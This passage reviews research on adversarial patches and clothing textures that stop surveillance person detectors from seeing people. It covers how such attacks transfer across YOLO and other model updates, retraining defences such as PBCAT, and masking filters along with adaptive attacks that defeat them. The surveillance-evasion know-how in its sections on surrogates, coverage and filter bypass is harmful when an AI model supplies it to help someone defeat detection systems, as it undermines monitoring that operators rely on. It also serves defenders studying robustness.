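In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) summarise that study and report a larger one of their own. They trained six YOLO models on each of seven combinations of three ship photograph collections, then tested attacks made with each of the 42 resulting detectors against all 42. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 and made the detectors report ships that weren't there, so it differs from a printed pattern in both the size of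 its changes and its purpose.

Surrogates trained on all three collections produced more effective attacks than those trained on one. When the surrogate and target shared no training data, however, surrogates trained on two collections did not do significantly better than those trained on one. Manasut and colleagues infer that more data helps the attacker mainly by making overlap with the target's training data more likely.

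When a vendor retrains a model by adding new footage to its old training set, the old and new versions share much of their training data. The closest published analogue is in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), which compared copies of the same detector trained on different sets of images. Image changes computed on the first copy cut the second's mean AP from 58.70 to 13.14, and changes computed on the second left the first with a mean AP of 22.15. The changes were digital, not physical, but the results suggest that ordinary retraining without a new architecture may remove little of an attack's effect.

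Attacks can transfer between models that share no training images. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, attacks transferred even though the surrogate and the target each learned from 5,900 images with none in common. They transferred about as well when the surrogate learned from only a fifth as many.

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* cites earlier work by Inkawhich and colleagues in which attacks remained effective even when the models shared no training data, provided they had many class labels in common. Bayer and colleagues report that Naseer and colleagues learned to generate attacks from paintings, cartoons or medical images, and that these attacks fooled classifiers of everyday photographs.

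Almost every surveillance detector has classes for people and cars, and public datasets contain both. Keeping its footage private may therefore protect a vendor less than it would seem to.

### Similar architecture

Training two models on the same data doesn't always make a patch transfer between them. The patches that Hoory and colleagues computed on YOLOv2 failed on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, although all three detectors were trained on the same COCO images. Alvarez and colleagues (2023), whose work on image classifiers Bayer and colleagues summarise, found that attacks transferred better when they were stronger and when the architectures were similar.

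Yan and colleagues, however, report that their patches transferred between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The two results are compatible if the later patches were stronger. A pattern that lowers the old model's score by 10 logits can still work after a change of architecture that would defeat a pattern that lowers it by only 4.

Whether a pattern lasts also depends on which detector replaces which. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), attacks computed on Faster R-CNN had very little effect on SSD, a detector that works in a single pass, while attacks computed on SSD transferred comparatively well. The ratio of the two gradients' lengths can explain this difference because it inverts when the direction is reversed (2 becomes one half), whereas the cosine of the angle between them stays the same. Curvature may also contribute. To learn whether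 old patterns will work on the new detector, an operator has to test patterns computed on the old detector against the new one.

### The surrogate model

Patterns computed on weak detectors tend to transfer poorly. *CBA* (2023), a study of attacks on detectors for aerial images, found this for a patch made on YOLOv2. It attributes the result to the limited information a poor detector gives the optimisation, which may be enough to fool that detector but not a more powerful one. In the ship experiments of Manasut and colleagues, YOLOv3-tiny was the least effective surrogate, and Bayer and colleagues generally got better patches from larger models.

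Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates produced the attacks that transferred best. This can be consistent with the result from Bayer's group, because Demontis and colleagues varied how strongly they regularised each kind of model, whereas Bayer's group compared networks of different sizes, and a large network can still respond smoothly. The reasoning of Demontis and colleagues also applies directly to updates. The function that a highly irregular model learns changes a lot with the training data, so an attack may rely on a local minimum that exists in only one trained copy. It can then fail even against the same type of model retrained on other data.

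A pattern computed on a small detector copied from a camera could therefore work better at first but lose its effect sooner than one computed on a larger public model. No published test has compared the two before and after a vendor's update.

Optimising a pattern against several surrogate models at once favours the responses they have in common. Suppose the gradients of any two models have the same length and a cosine of 0.3. A pattern aligned with the average of four such gradients has a cosine of about 0.44 with the gradient of a fifth, unseen model. Adding more surrogates can't raise that cosine above about 0.55. On each of the four models, however, the pattern achieves only 69 percent of the drop in score that a pattern made for that model alone would achieve.

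*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites several studies in which computing an attack on a group of models made it more effective against a model outside the group. *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization* (2024) applied this method to physical textures, using one-stage, two-stage and transformer-based detectors together. If the group already includes the kind of model that a vendor adopts next, the pattern may work almost as well after the update.

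### Area covered

A larger pattern should last longer, other things being equal. Ink can change each pixel only by a limited amount, but under the linear approximation the total drop in the detector's score is the sum of the contributions from all the covered pixels. Covering more pixels therefore produces a larger drop, which leaves more margin if an update weakens the pattern's effect.

There is no direct evidence that covering more of the person helps a pattern last across model versions. Bayer and colleagues, for example, always made the patch three quarters as wide as the shorter side of the person's box, so they couldn't measure the effect of size. Coverage alone isn't sufficient, though. Li and colleagues tested two patterns that covered the whole outfit, AdvTexture and UV-Attack, and UV-Attack kept far more of its effect on YOLOv8.

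### Do models learn the same fragile features?

None of these factors explains why separately trained models share a weakness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer an influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that ordinary photographs contain faint regularities that help predict the correct label but can be reversed by a small change to the image. Training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so models trained on similar data learn similar fragile regularities.

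They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With a label $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

The fragile features are those that meet the first condition and fail the second.

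To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed small photographs very slightly until a standard model assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, nearly every picture now had the wrong label. A new model trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3 percent of unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and about 10 percent for guessing. In a second version, they always changed a given class to the same wrong one, so a model that learned from the visible content would misclassify the test pictures. The model trained on this version still classified 43.7 percent of them correctly.

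They also used a model called ResNet-50 to alter pictures in this way, then trained five architectures on those pictures. The architectures that learned most from the pictures were also the ones most often fooled by attacks computed on ResNet-50, as expected if attacks transfer through shared fragile features.

Gabriel Goh showed that in the first version of the experiment, a little visible information leaks into the new labels and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. The second version is less open to this criticism because its visible content misleads the model. Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that don't transfer and from which a new model can't learn, so some weaknesses are specific to a particular model. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) reports that he attributes such "bugs" to limited data, overfitting or labelling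 errors. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some weaknesses are model-specific and others come from shared features. They take Nakkiran's result as support for their account, since the attacks without shared features were the ones that failed to transfer.

A more basic objection is that the features may be less useful than they appear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the features were useful, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning*, later tests found that the features work in supervised learning, where every example has a label, but work poorly in self-supervised learning and when a model moves to a new task. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the features are real aspects of the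 world or artifacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples are instead caused by superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal signals than it can keep separate.

The objection about usefulness matters less for updates because detectors such as YOLO learn from labelled pictures, the setting where the fragile features are useful. An old and a new version could therefore share those features. If they do, retraining on more footage of the same kind will tend to restore the weakness that an old pattern exploits. A pattern that relies on an accident of one model should fail after almost any retraining. The mixed results from successive YOLO versions are consistent with there being patterns of both kinds.

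Many models can also share an accidental quirk, and their sensitivity to mid-grey may be an example. The results from Ilyas and colleagues may not carry over to a printed shirt, because they tested classifiers with changes that covered the whole image and were too faint for people to notice.

### Misleading a model and removing information

A computed pattern misleads the detector but leaves most of the evidence of a person in the image, including the wearer's head, legs and outline. Because that image still differs from one of an empty street, some detector could tell the two apart, and retraining can move the vendor's model towards one that does.

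Covering an object or dazzling the sensor works differently, by removing information from the image. A board hides whatever is behind it, and glare can drive pixels to their maximum value, which erases the scene's detail. If the scenes with and without a person produce exactly the same image, every detector must give both the same score, whatever its weights. The loss is rarely that complete. A face mask, for instance, leaves the eyes and forehead visible, and a retrained model can make better use of them, although it cannot recover the hidden mouth.

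Most printed patches both mislead the detector and cover part of the person. In the pedestrian test by Thys and colleagues, random noise hid about 13 percent of people and the best computed patch about 74 percent. If retraining removed all of the misleading effect and none of the covering effect, the survival ratio would be about 0.17. A ratio near that level may mean that the new detector has corrected nearly everything retraining can correct. The lowest ratios in the comparisons between detector versions, 0.14 to 0.19, are in this range, though the share due to covering probably varies by pattern.

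A test can separate the effect of a computed pattern from the effect of covering by including an uncomputed pattern of the same size. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) did something similar for patterns built from irregular cells in five colour palettes. Across a range of YOLO architectures, the computed versions lowered AP by about 37 percent on average relative to reference patterns, so covering alone didn't explain the loss. The colour of a plain patch can also affect detection, as the sensitivity to mid-grey shows, so an evaluator would do well to try more than one.

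The distinction also affects whether stored video can be usefully reanalysed. A newer detector may find a person in a patterned shirt in old recordings, but no later version can recover detail the sensor failed to record because glare washed out the frame. An investigator would then need footage from another moment or another camera.

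## Retraining a detector against known patterns

A vendor that learns of a pattern can train its detector to find people who wear it, rather than wait for the next model to weaken the pattern by accident. This works well against old patterns. In one experiment, two old patches kept only 7 and 22 percent of their effect on the retrained detector, less than after most of the ordinary upgrades compared earlier. New patterns computed against the retrained detector are harder to resist, and how well the detector resists them depends heavily on how the vendor retrained it.

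### Two ways to retrain

The simpler method is to train the detector on the pattern as one more thing that people wear. The vendor obtains a photograph or image file of the pattern and pastes it onto people in its labelled training pictures, leaving the boxes marked "person" unchanged. Training then continues as usual, and whenever the detector misses a person wearing the pattern, the training software adjusts the weights to raise that person's score. The pattern stays the same throughout.

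Adversarial training uses a pattern that keeps changing. For each batch of pictures, the software computes a pattern that fools the detector as it stands at that moment, then adjusts the weights so that the detector finds the people anyway. By the next batch the last pattern works less well, so the software computes another. In symbols:

$$\text{known pattern: }\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta;\,x\oplus P_{old},\,y)\big]$$

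$$\text{adversarial training: }\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{P\in B}\,L(\theta;\,x\oplus P,\,y)\Big]$$

Again, $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $x$ for a training picture and $y$ for its correct boxes and labels. The loss $L$ grows with the detector's errors. $B$ is the set of patterns the software may use, limited in area and in how far they may change each pixel.

The inner maximum in the second formula represents the attacker, who searches $B$ for the pattern that causes the greatest loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum represents the vendor, who adjusts the weights to lower the average loss under those worst patterns. A detector that works against the worst pattern in $B$ works against all of them, including ones nobody has printed yet. In practice, the software finds only an approximate worst case, because the exact search is too hard. The formula also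 gives no guarantee for patterns outside $B$, such as a print that covers a whole outfit when $B$ includes only small squares.

### What a detector learns from one pattern

The Fraunhofer group that compared 28 detectors has since tested the simpler procedure over several rounds in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026). They computed a patch against YOLOv10, then retrained the detector with that patch on about a quarter of the people in COCO's training pictures. They repeated the process, computing a new patch against each retrained detector, until they had five retrained generations. They call this adversarial training, but the patches stay fixed during each retraining, so it is closer to the first formula than to the second.

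The tests used four more patches made against each generation of the detector and kept out of the training. Every retrained detector did better than the original on the test patches made to fool the original. Training on one pattern therefore gave some protection against similar patterns made by the same method against the same detector.

Fresh patches made against the retrained detectors lowered AP, which runs from 0 to 1 here, much more on average than the first patches did. In the series with one patch per round, the average drop across all pairings of detector and patch was 0.10, and the largest was 0.16. The detectors scored about 0.52 when people carried plain grey patches, so the average result was about 0.42. Only about half the people in the test pictures carried a patch, so the loss among those who did must have been larger. Bayer and colleagues show the separate pairings as shades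 in a grid and give no exact figure for fresh patches against the first retrained detector.

Three patches per round worked better than one, but retraining still restored only part of the performance lost to fresh patches, and the group concludes that this kind of training is not enough on its own. The hardening also affected other operators. When the training set kept all earlier patches, patches from later rounds tended to do more damage to 21 ordinary detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLO12, though the trend was uneven.

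A second comparison shows how much it matters whether the attacker responds. AD-YOLO, a method from 2021, trains a model to recognise the patches themselves. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested it with patches computed against undefended detectors, and it raised Faster R-CNN's average AP for people from 46.37 to 72.77. Another team rebuilt AD-YOLO around Faster R-CNN and computed new patches against the defended system. AP was then 39.0, compared with 37.3 with no defence. The two tests used different patches and versions of the method, but the difference between the two gains is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

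Training on more varied patches helps against patterns the vendor hasn't seen. Zheng and colleagues built a collection of 94 kinds of patch and report that training existing defences on it improved their AP by 15.09 percent on average. Most of those defences are separate models that detect patches, so the gain for a retrained detector could differ. *IPG* (2025) proposes an efficient way to generate varied patches for adversarial training and reports that models trained on them became more robust.

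### PBCAT

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind UV-Attack, rebuilt AD-YOLO to compare it with their own method. Their paper *PBCAT*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV, applied the full min-max procedure to person detection. The name stands for patch-based composite adversarial training. The training is "composite" because it alters pictures in two ways, adding strong patches to some of the objects and very faint noise to the whole picture.

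Each object in a training picture has a 50 percent chance of receiving a patch. The software picks a random spot, usually near the middle of the object's box, and marks out a square with sides about 28 percent as long as the box's diagonal. If the patch were always in the same part of the box, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch. The software then divides the square into 64 smaller ones, uses the gradient to measure how strongly each affects the detector's error, and keeps the most influential half. It can change each pixel in those squares by up to 64 levels out of 255. The noise over the whole picture changes pixels by at most 4 levels, too little for a person to notice.

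Finding a worst-case pattern normally takes many passes through the network for each adjustment of the weights. In an appendix, *PBCAT* (2025) calculates how many passes earlier methods would need if they were extended from classifiers to detectors. One of them would need $n\times k\times(1+t)$ passes for $n$ objects, $k$ steps and $t$ candidate positions, or 250 passes for 5 people, 10 steps and 4 positions. The PBCAT method needs only one, because it uses the same calculation to update both the weights and the pixels. It reuses each batch of pictures several times while the pattern improves.

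Li, Zhu and colleagues trained detectors on COCO's 118,287 images, which cover 80 kinds of objects, then tested them on people. One attack was a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method and pasted into INRIA Person photographs. The other two, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, were clothing textures on a computer-rendered person. AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage cloth. All three were adaptive attacks, made with full access to each defended detector. The table gives average precision (AP) for Faster R-CNN, counting a detection as correct if it overlaps the person by at least half.

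| Defence | Photographs, no attack | Patch | Rendered scenes, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AD-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Jedi is a filter that tries to find and remove patches before the detector processes the image. In the paper's table, it did best against the patch among the ten defences that don't use adversarial training, although the paper's text ranks another filter first, at 57.1. None of the ten scored above 6.0 against either texture. AdvOD, an earlier form of adversarial training that uses only faint noise, performed far better against clothing than any of the filters, although its designers had not built it for physical attacks.

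The textures also test how well PBCAT handles patterns unlike those it trained on, since its training included no patterned outfits. It still detected many of the wearers, while the undefended detector found almost none. But a new texture lowered its AP by 32 to 36 points, so an attacker with access to the retrained model would still benefit considerably from a new outfit.

Old patterns did much worse. The researchers took two kinds of patch computed against the ordinary Faster R-CNN and applied them to the PBCAT version, as if the attacker had kept the old print. T-SEA, which is designed to transfer between models, cut the ordinary detector's AP from 96.2 to 31.7 but the retrained detector's only from 95.4 to 90.9, a survival ratio of 0.07. A natural-looking patch took 41.8 points from the ordinary detector and 9.1 from the retrained one, a ratio of 0.22. The freshly computed patch in the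 table took 58.9 points from the ordinary detector and 17.8 from the retrained one, so recomputing recovered about 30 percent of the original effect.

#### Why the faint noise matters

The researchers also trained versions of the detector with parts of the method left out. Training with square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4 against a new patch and below 2 against both textures, which is no better than an untrained defence, even against patches. Adding faint noise raised AP to 72.8 against the patch and to 24.9 and 19.5 against the textures. Choosing the influential parts of each patch as well brought the figures to about the level in the table.

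This is a problem for a vendor that plans to train only on patches. One possible reason for the failure is that a training patch could change pixels by only a quarter of the full range, while ink can change them much more. The relation between gradients and transfer suggests another reason, which is that training with noise over the whole picture may make the detector less sensitive to small changes anywhere, and this would weaken every pattern. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

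Training with larger patches didn't help either. When the researchers doubled the patch's width, AP against AdvTexture fell from 50.8 to 24.6, and even the score against ordinary patches got worse. They suspect that the larger patches hid too much of each object and that the model lacked the capacity to learn to handle them.

#### How far the result extends

The gains were uneven on the other two detectors. For FCOS, which works in a single pass, PBCAT raised AP against the new patch only from 53.9 to 58.0, but against AdvTexture it raised AP from 0.0 to 55.1. For DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it raised AP from 2.4 to 56.3 against the patch and from 2.8 to 56.8 against AdvCaT, but AP against AdvTexture was still only 16.8. A vendor couldn't assume from the Faster R-CNN results that its own detector would be equally safe against the same shirt.

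On COCO, which has more varied scenes, the retrained Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 34.5 for people when patches covered 1 to 5 percent of each box, up from 17.5 without retraining. These patches didn't have to be printable, so they are a harsher test than a real garment.

The physical evidence is thin. Li, Zhu and colleagues ran the ordinary and retrained detectors on four videos of people in patterned clothes, indoors and outdoors, supplied by the designers of the two textures. They report that the ordinary detector often missed the wearer and the retrained one found the wearer in most frames, but they give no count. They argue that digital tests are enough because printing and lighting only weaken an attack. That argument is reasonable for comparing defences, but less so for predicting how a particular camera will perform at night or at long range.

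### Protection lost in a later update

Vendors usually retrain a detector more than once. In the Fraunhofer experiment, detectors trained on only the three newest patches were worse at resisting the previous round's patches than the preceding generation of detectors had been. Software engineers call this a regression, meaning that an update breaks something that used to work. Keeping every earlier patch in the training set prevented it.

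Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, measured this kind of loss in image classifiers. They took seven published models, all trained to resist attacks, and considered every case of one replacing another. The test pictures were 2,000 small images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats and trucks, and the attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. They counted the pictures on which the old model withstood attack and the new one didn't:

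$$\text{robustness negative flips}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{old model correct on }x'_j\ \text{ and }\ \text{new model wrong on }x''_j\big]$$

Here $m$ is the number of test pictures, $x'_j$ is picture $j$ with the best attack found against the old model, and $x''_j$ is the same picture with the best attack found against the new one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

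Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2 to 6 percent of all pictures went from safe to vulnerable. In the worst of the ten updates that Angioni and colleagues studied more closely, attacks fooled the old model on 41.55 percent of pictures and the new one on 40.65 percent. But 6.30 percent of all pictures, or about one in nine of those that had been safe, became vulnerable. The overall rate fell only because slightly more pictures, 7.20 percent, went from vulnerable to safe.

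The attacks were new for each model, so these figures don't count old attacks that began to work. Closer evidence for an unchanged print comes from Lapid and colleagues, whose patch did more damage to a newer YOLO model than to the one it was made on. The flips show that a better average can hide new weaknesses, for instance in one camera position or for one kind of clothing.

The remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, continues adversarial training on the new model with two extra terms in the loss. One keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before this extra training. The other keeps them close to the old model's outputs on attacked pictures that the old model got right. Across the ten updates, this reduced robustness flips by only 0.18 percentage points on average, and in three of the ten it increased them. Errors on unaltered pictures fell more, by 1.62 points. The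 paper presents the method as a way to mitigate the problem, not prevent it.

One of the comparison methods fine-tuned the new model on unaltered pictures alone and tried to preserve the old model's correct answers on those. In one update, the error rate on unaltered pictures fell from 12.89 to 5.35 percent, but the share of pictures on which attacks succeeded rose from 40.65 to 84.05 percent. If detectors behave the same way, routine retraining on new street footage could undo protection the vendor had added earlier, and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the loss.

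#### Adding new attacks one at a time

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied how to protect a deployed model against new attacks without losing its existing protection. Under their goal, continual adaptive robustness, the model's loss may rise to a set limit when a new attack appears. By the end of a grace period, the vendor must bring the loss below a second, lower limit for every attack known so far.

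The method trains the model against one attack, then fine-tunes it briefly whenever another appears. It adds a penalty for the distance between the model's logits on an unaltered image and on the attacked version. This penalty is based on a proof that the difference between the model's losses under two attacks is bounded by how far each attack can move the logits. A model whose logits barely move under one attack should therefore lose less robustness when it is fine-tuned against another.

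On CIFAR-10, a model trained against one attack correctly classified 69.70 percent of pictures altered by that attack. After fine-tuning against a second attack, which slightly warps the picture, its accuracy on the first attack fell to 45.45 percent. With the penalty in both training stages, accuracy on the first attack fell only from 69.84 to 62.22 percent.

After training on four attacks in sequence, the researchers tested the models on pictures altered by whichever attack was worst for each picture. A model fine-tuned on only the newest attack each time got 2.49 percent of the pictures right. Mixing earlier attacks back into the training raised this to 29.44 percent, and adding the penalty raised it to 34.92 percent. Training from scratch on all four attacks together reached 37.44 percent but took 61 hours. The whole sequence took about 27 hours, including little more than three for the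 last fine-tuning. On two other image datasets, training from scratch also gave better results than fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues tested classifiers and did not use printed patches, so their figures can't be applied to cameras. Their ranking agrees with the Fraunhofer result on detectors, where keeping old patches in the training set also prevented the loss of protection against them. A vendor that drops a pattern from the training set after fixing it risks having to fix it again.

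### What retraining costs the vendor

Retraining reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly in the detector experiments, but even a small loss matters when nearly everyone a camera sees is wearing ordinary clothes. PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on unpatterned people from 96.2 to 95.4, and the Fraunhofer retraining lowered YOLOv10's from 0.59 to 0.58. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people pass a camera and 100 of them wear a pattern. Retraining lets the detector find 60 wearers it would have missed, but it also makes it miss another half a percent of everyone else, or about 5,000 people. That exchange may be acceptable to an operator looking for deliberate evaders but not to a vendor that sells its product on overall accuracy.

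Retraining may also cause false alarms. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many people in the training pictures carry a patch, the detector may come to treat the patch as part of a person. It could then report a person where there is only a patterned bag or a poster. For this reason, they placed patches on a quarter of the people, while PBCAT used half. An operator can't tell from AP whether either choice prevents false alarms, because AP combines false alarms and missed people in one score. A direct test would be to put the pattern on walls, parked cars and clothes racks and count the false alarms.

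The training is practical for a company. *PBCAT* reports that, on eight Nvidia 3090 graphics cards, its method took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, 38 for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR, which is 29 to 50 percent longer than AdvOD. These times exclude a compute-intensive first step, adversarial training of the backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features) on a very large collection of pictures. Backbones already trained this way exist for common designs, but the researchers had none for YOLO models, so they left YOLO out. They expect the method to work there too if someone does the first step.

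Retraining does not change the number of calculations per picture, so the detector runs as fast as before, whereas a filter adds work to every frame. Network size is more likely to be the limit. PBCAT's main results come from a fairly large model trained on pictures at least 800 pixels on the shorter side, about twice the width of the YOLOv2 input described earlier. If limited capacity was what made training with large patches fail, a small detector on a camera's own processor may learn less resistance and may lose more ordinary accuracy in the process. A vendor that runs detection on its servers can use a larger network.

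## Adding filters and cross-checks around the detector

A vendor can also leave the detector's weights unchanged and change the software around it. That software can paint over a suspicious patch before the detector receives the image, run the detector on many partly covered copies of the image, or check the detector's output against other evidence, such as neighbouring frames or thermal images. A pattern that the new software misses still works as well as before.

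### Painting over the patch

A masking filter marks the pixels in the camera's image that seem to belong to an adversarial patch, fills them, usually with black, and passes the result to the detector. If it marks the right pixels, the patch's pattern is gone, and the detector has to find the person from what is left, such as the head, legs and outline.

The filter can't restore what the patch hid. A black square covers the chest just as the print did, so any effect that came from covering the person remains. Zheng and colleagues found that filters located large patches more easily than small ones but protected the detector less well against them, presumably because painting over a large patch hides more of the person. If clothing is patterned all over, a filter that marked the pattern perfectly would erase most of the wearer. Most existing defences, as *PBCAT* points out, target only patches.

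The choice of fill matters less. Zheng and colleagues found that black worked better than grey, while software that tried to reconstruct the hidden pixels helped some filters but not others. The result for grey fits the sensitivity to mid-grey that Bayer and colleagues noticed, though neither group tested the connection.

### Nine filters on the same patches

Researchers used to test each filter with their own patches, placements and settings, which made the results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors under the same conditions. Nine are masking filters, and the other two come with mathematical guarantees. The researchers pasted each of 94 patches into 1,000 photographs, which gave 94,000 test pictures.

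The table shows AP for people, averaged over the detectors. The lowest score is the filter's worst result for any combination of patch and detector.

| Filter | How it finds a patch | With patches | Lowest score | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Marks areas that a model of ordinary images fails to reproduce | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | Marks areas that don't belong with their surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
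| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| AD-YOLO | Treats "patch" as one more class of object | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | Looks for areas with unusually dense, irregular detail | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
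| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong signals inside a network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | Uses an image generator to locate and repaint patches | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

Without a filter, the detectors scored 92.70 on ordinary pictures. Zheng and colleagues report that the unfiltered average fell to 30.74 with patches, which would mean that NutNet more than doubled the score. The 30.74 figure is probably too low. In the paper's breakdown by attack, the unfiltered scores for five kinds of patch average about 52. Only three other attacks were tested on every detector, and even scores of zero for all three would leave the average above 30.74. The scores with NutNet in the same breakdown average 76.5, in line with the table.

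The correction makes both filters seem less effective. If the published baseline is right, the patches kept 21 percent of their effect with NutNet and 51 percent with SAC, measured against each system's own score on ordinary pictures. With a baseline of 52, they kept 32 percent and 78 percent. NutNet still removes most of the effect, but SAC removes little of it.

A filter that helps on average can also harm a particular detector. Adding NutNet lowered YOLOv7's score against patches from 65.14 to 63.66 and its score on ordinary pictures from 95.58 to 87.20. NutNet and LGS tend to mistake parts of the background for patches and paint over them. SAC, AD-YOLO and NAPGuard hardly changed the results on ordinary pictures, which makes NAPGuard attractive to an operator for whom patch attacks are rare.

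PAD, one of the leaders, is too slow for live video because it needs about 30 seconds per image. A Flock camera takes roughly 28 photographs of a typical vehicle, which would take PAD about 14 minutes to filter. SAC was the fastest of the nine, and Zheng and colleagues also rank NutNet among the faster ones.

The share of patches that a filter finds, which a vendor might advertise, is a poor guide to protection. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other filter, but attackers had the lowest success rate against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. An operator should ask how many people wearing an adversarial pattern the whole system detects.

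#### Natural-looking patterns

Some designers make patches that resemble ordinary pictures. Two of the patches in the benchmark look like dogs, and most filters did little against them. SAC left the AP almost unchanged, and NAPGuard raised it by only 7.78 and 2.78 points, compared with 40.47 points against the patch of Thys and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and ordinary patches, which counts against the usual explanation that filters detect fine, sharp detail and natural-looking patches lack it. The natural-looking patches did differ in their overall image statistics, both from ordinary patches and from one another, so Zheng and colleagues propose that a filter fails on whatever is unlike its training examples. Their results for a version of AdvTexture made on YOLOv2, which has unusual statistics but doesn't look natural,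 support this. They report that NAPGuard reached only 47.48 against it, compared with 72.87 against T-SEA, an ordinary-looking patch.

The dog patches were weak even without a defence. They lowered AP only to 73.48 and 71.23, while the patch of Thys and colleagues lowered it to 33.89. With NutNet in place, people with dog patches were still easier to detect (AP of about 81) than people with the more garish Thys patch (about 72). A natural-looking pattern may matter more to someone who wants to avoid attention from passers-by.

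A filter that fails on unfamiliar patches needs updates of its own. Zheng and colleagues retrained three filters on their collection, then tested them on two clothing designs they had left out. Against the "invisibility cloak" patch of Wu and colleagues, SAC's score rose from 4.17 to 71.29 and NAPGuard's from 52.21 to 73.16, but AD-YOLO's rose only from 18.29 to 22.36. The training collection also has to be broad. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on Apricot, an older collection of about 1,000 pictures, its score against the cloak patch fell to 43.85, so a vendor could in good faith ship an update that weakens a filter against some patches.

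#### Printed patches

The group also photographed 30 kinds of patch with a phone at three to nine metres, from different angles and under five levels of light. Filters that had done well on pasted patches generally did well on these photos too, and both LGS and NAPGuard removed a printed patch. PAD was the exception, because it often mistook the person for a patch and painted over them. An operator might never notice this mistake, since the person would be missing from the results.

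The filters did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the patches and helped the filters. A dim corridor where people walk towards the camera would therefore be a hard test for a filter.

### Attackers who know about the filter

All these scores come from patches designed without regard to the filter. Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on each filter and concluded that they can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to defeat, and AD-YOLO and NAPGuard also became much less effective. LGS depends on sharp changes between pixels, so a smoother patch could get past it.

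PAD held up best, but the test may overstate its robustness because a stronger attack might do more damage. PAD uses a large general-purpose model to divide the image into regions. The researchers couldn't compute the gradient through that model, so they attacked PAD indirectly, with patches that blended into their surroundings.

Against adaptive attacks, DIFFender lost less performance than NutNet because its image generator is partly random, which makes a patch harder to optimise. But NutNet ranked first against old patches and DIFFender ranked last, so the filter that works best against existing patches may not work best against an attacker who adapts.

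Jedi and Zmask were also relatively robust, for a different reason. They detect properties that a patch seems to need to work, and a patch without those properties fools the detector less. Jedi's good result against new patches in the *PBCAT* tests is consistent with this explanation, although Jedi ranked only seventh among the nine filters in the benchmark.

### Detecting on partly covered copies

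*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) hides the patch without having to find it. It makes many copies of the image and covers a different part of each, so at least one copy is bound to have the whole patch covered.

The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line blanked out, which gives 120 copies. If a person has a patch on the chest, a horizontal line just above the patch produces a copy that shows only the head and shoulders, and a line just below it produces one that shows only the hips and legs. The detector runs on the original and on every copy. If it finds the person in any copy, the person can appear in the final results even though the detector missed them in the full image.

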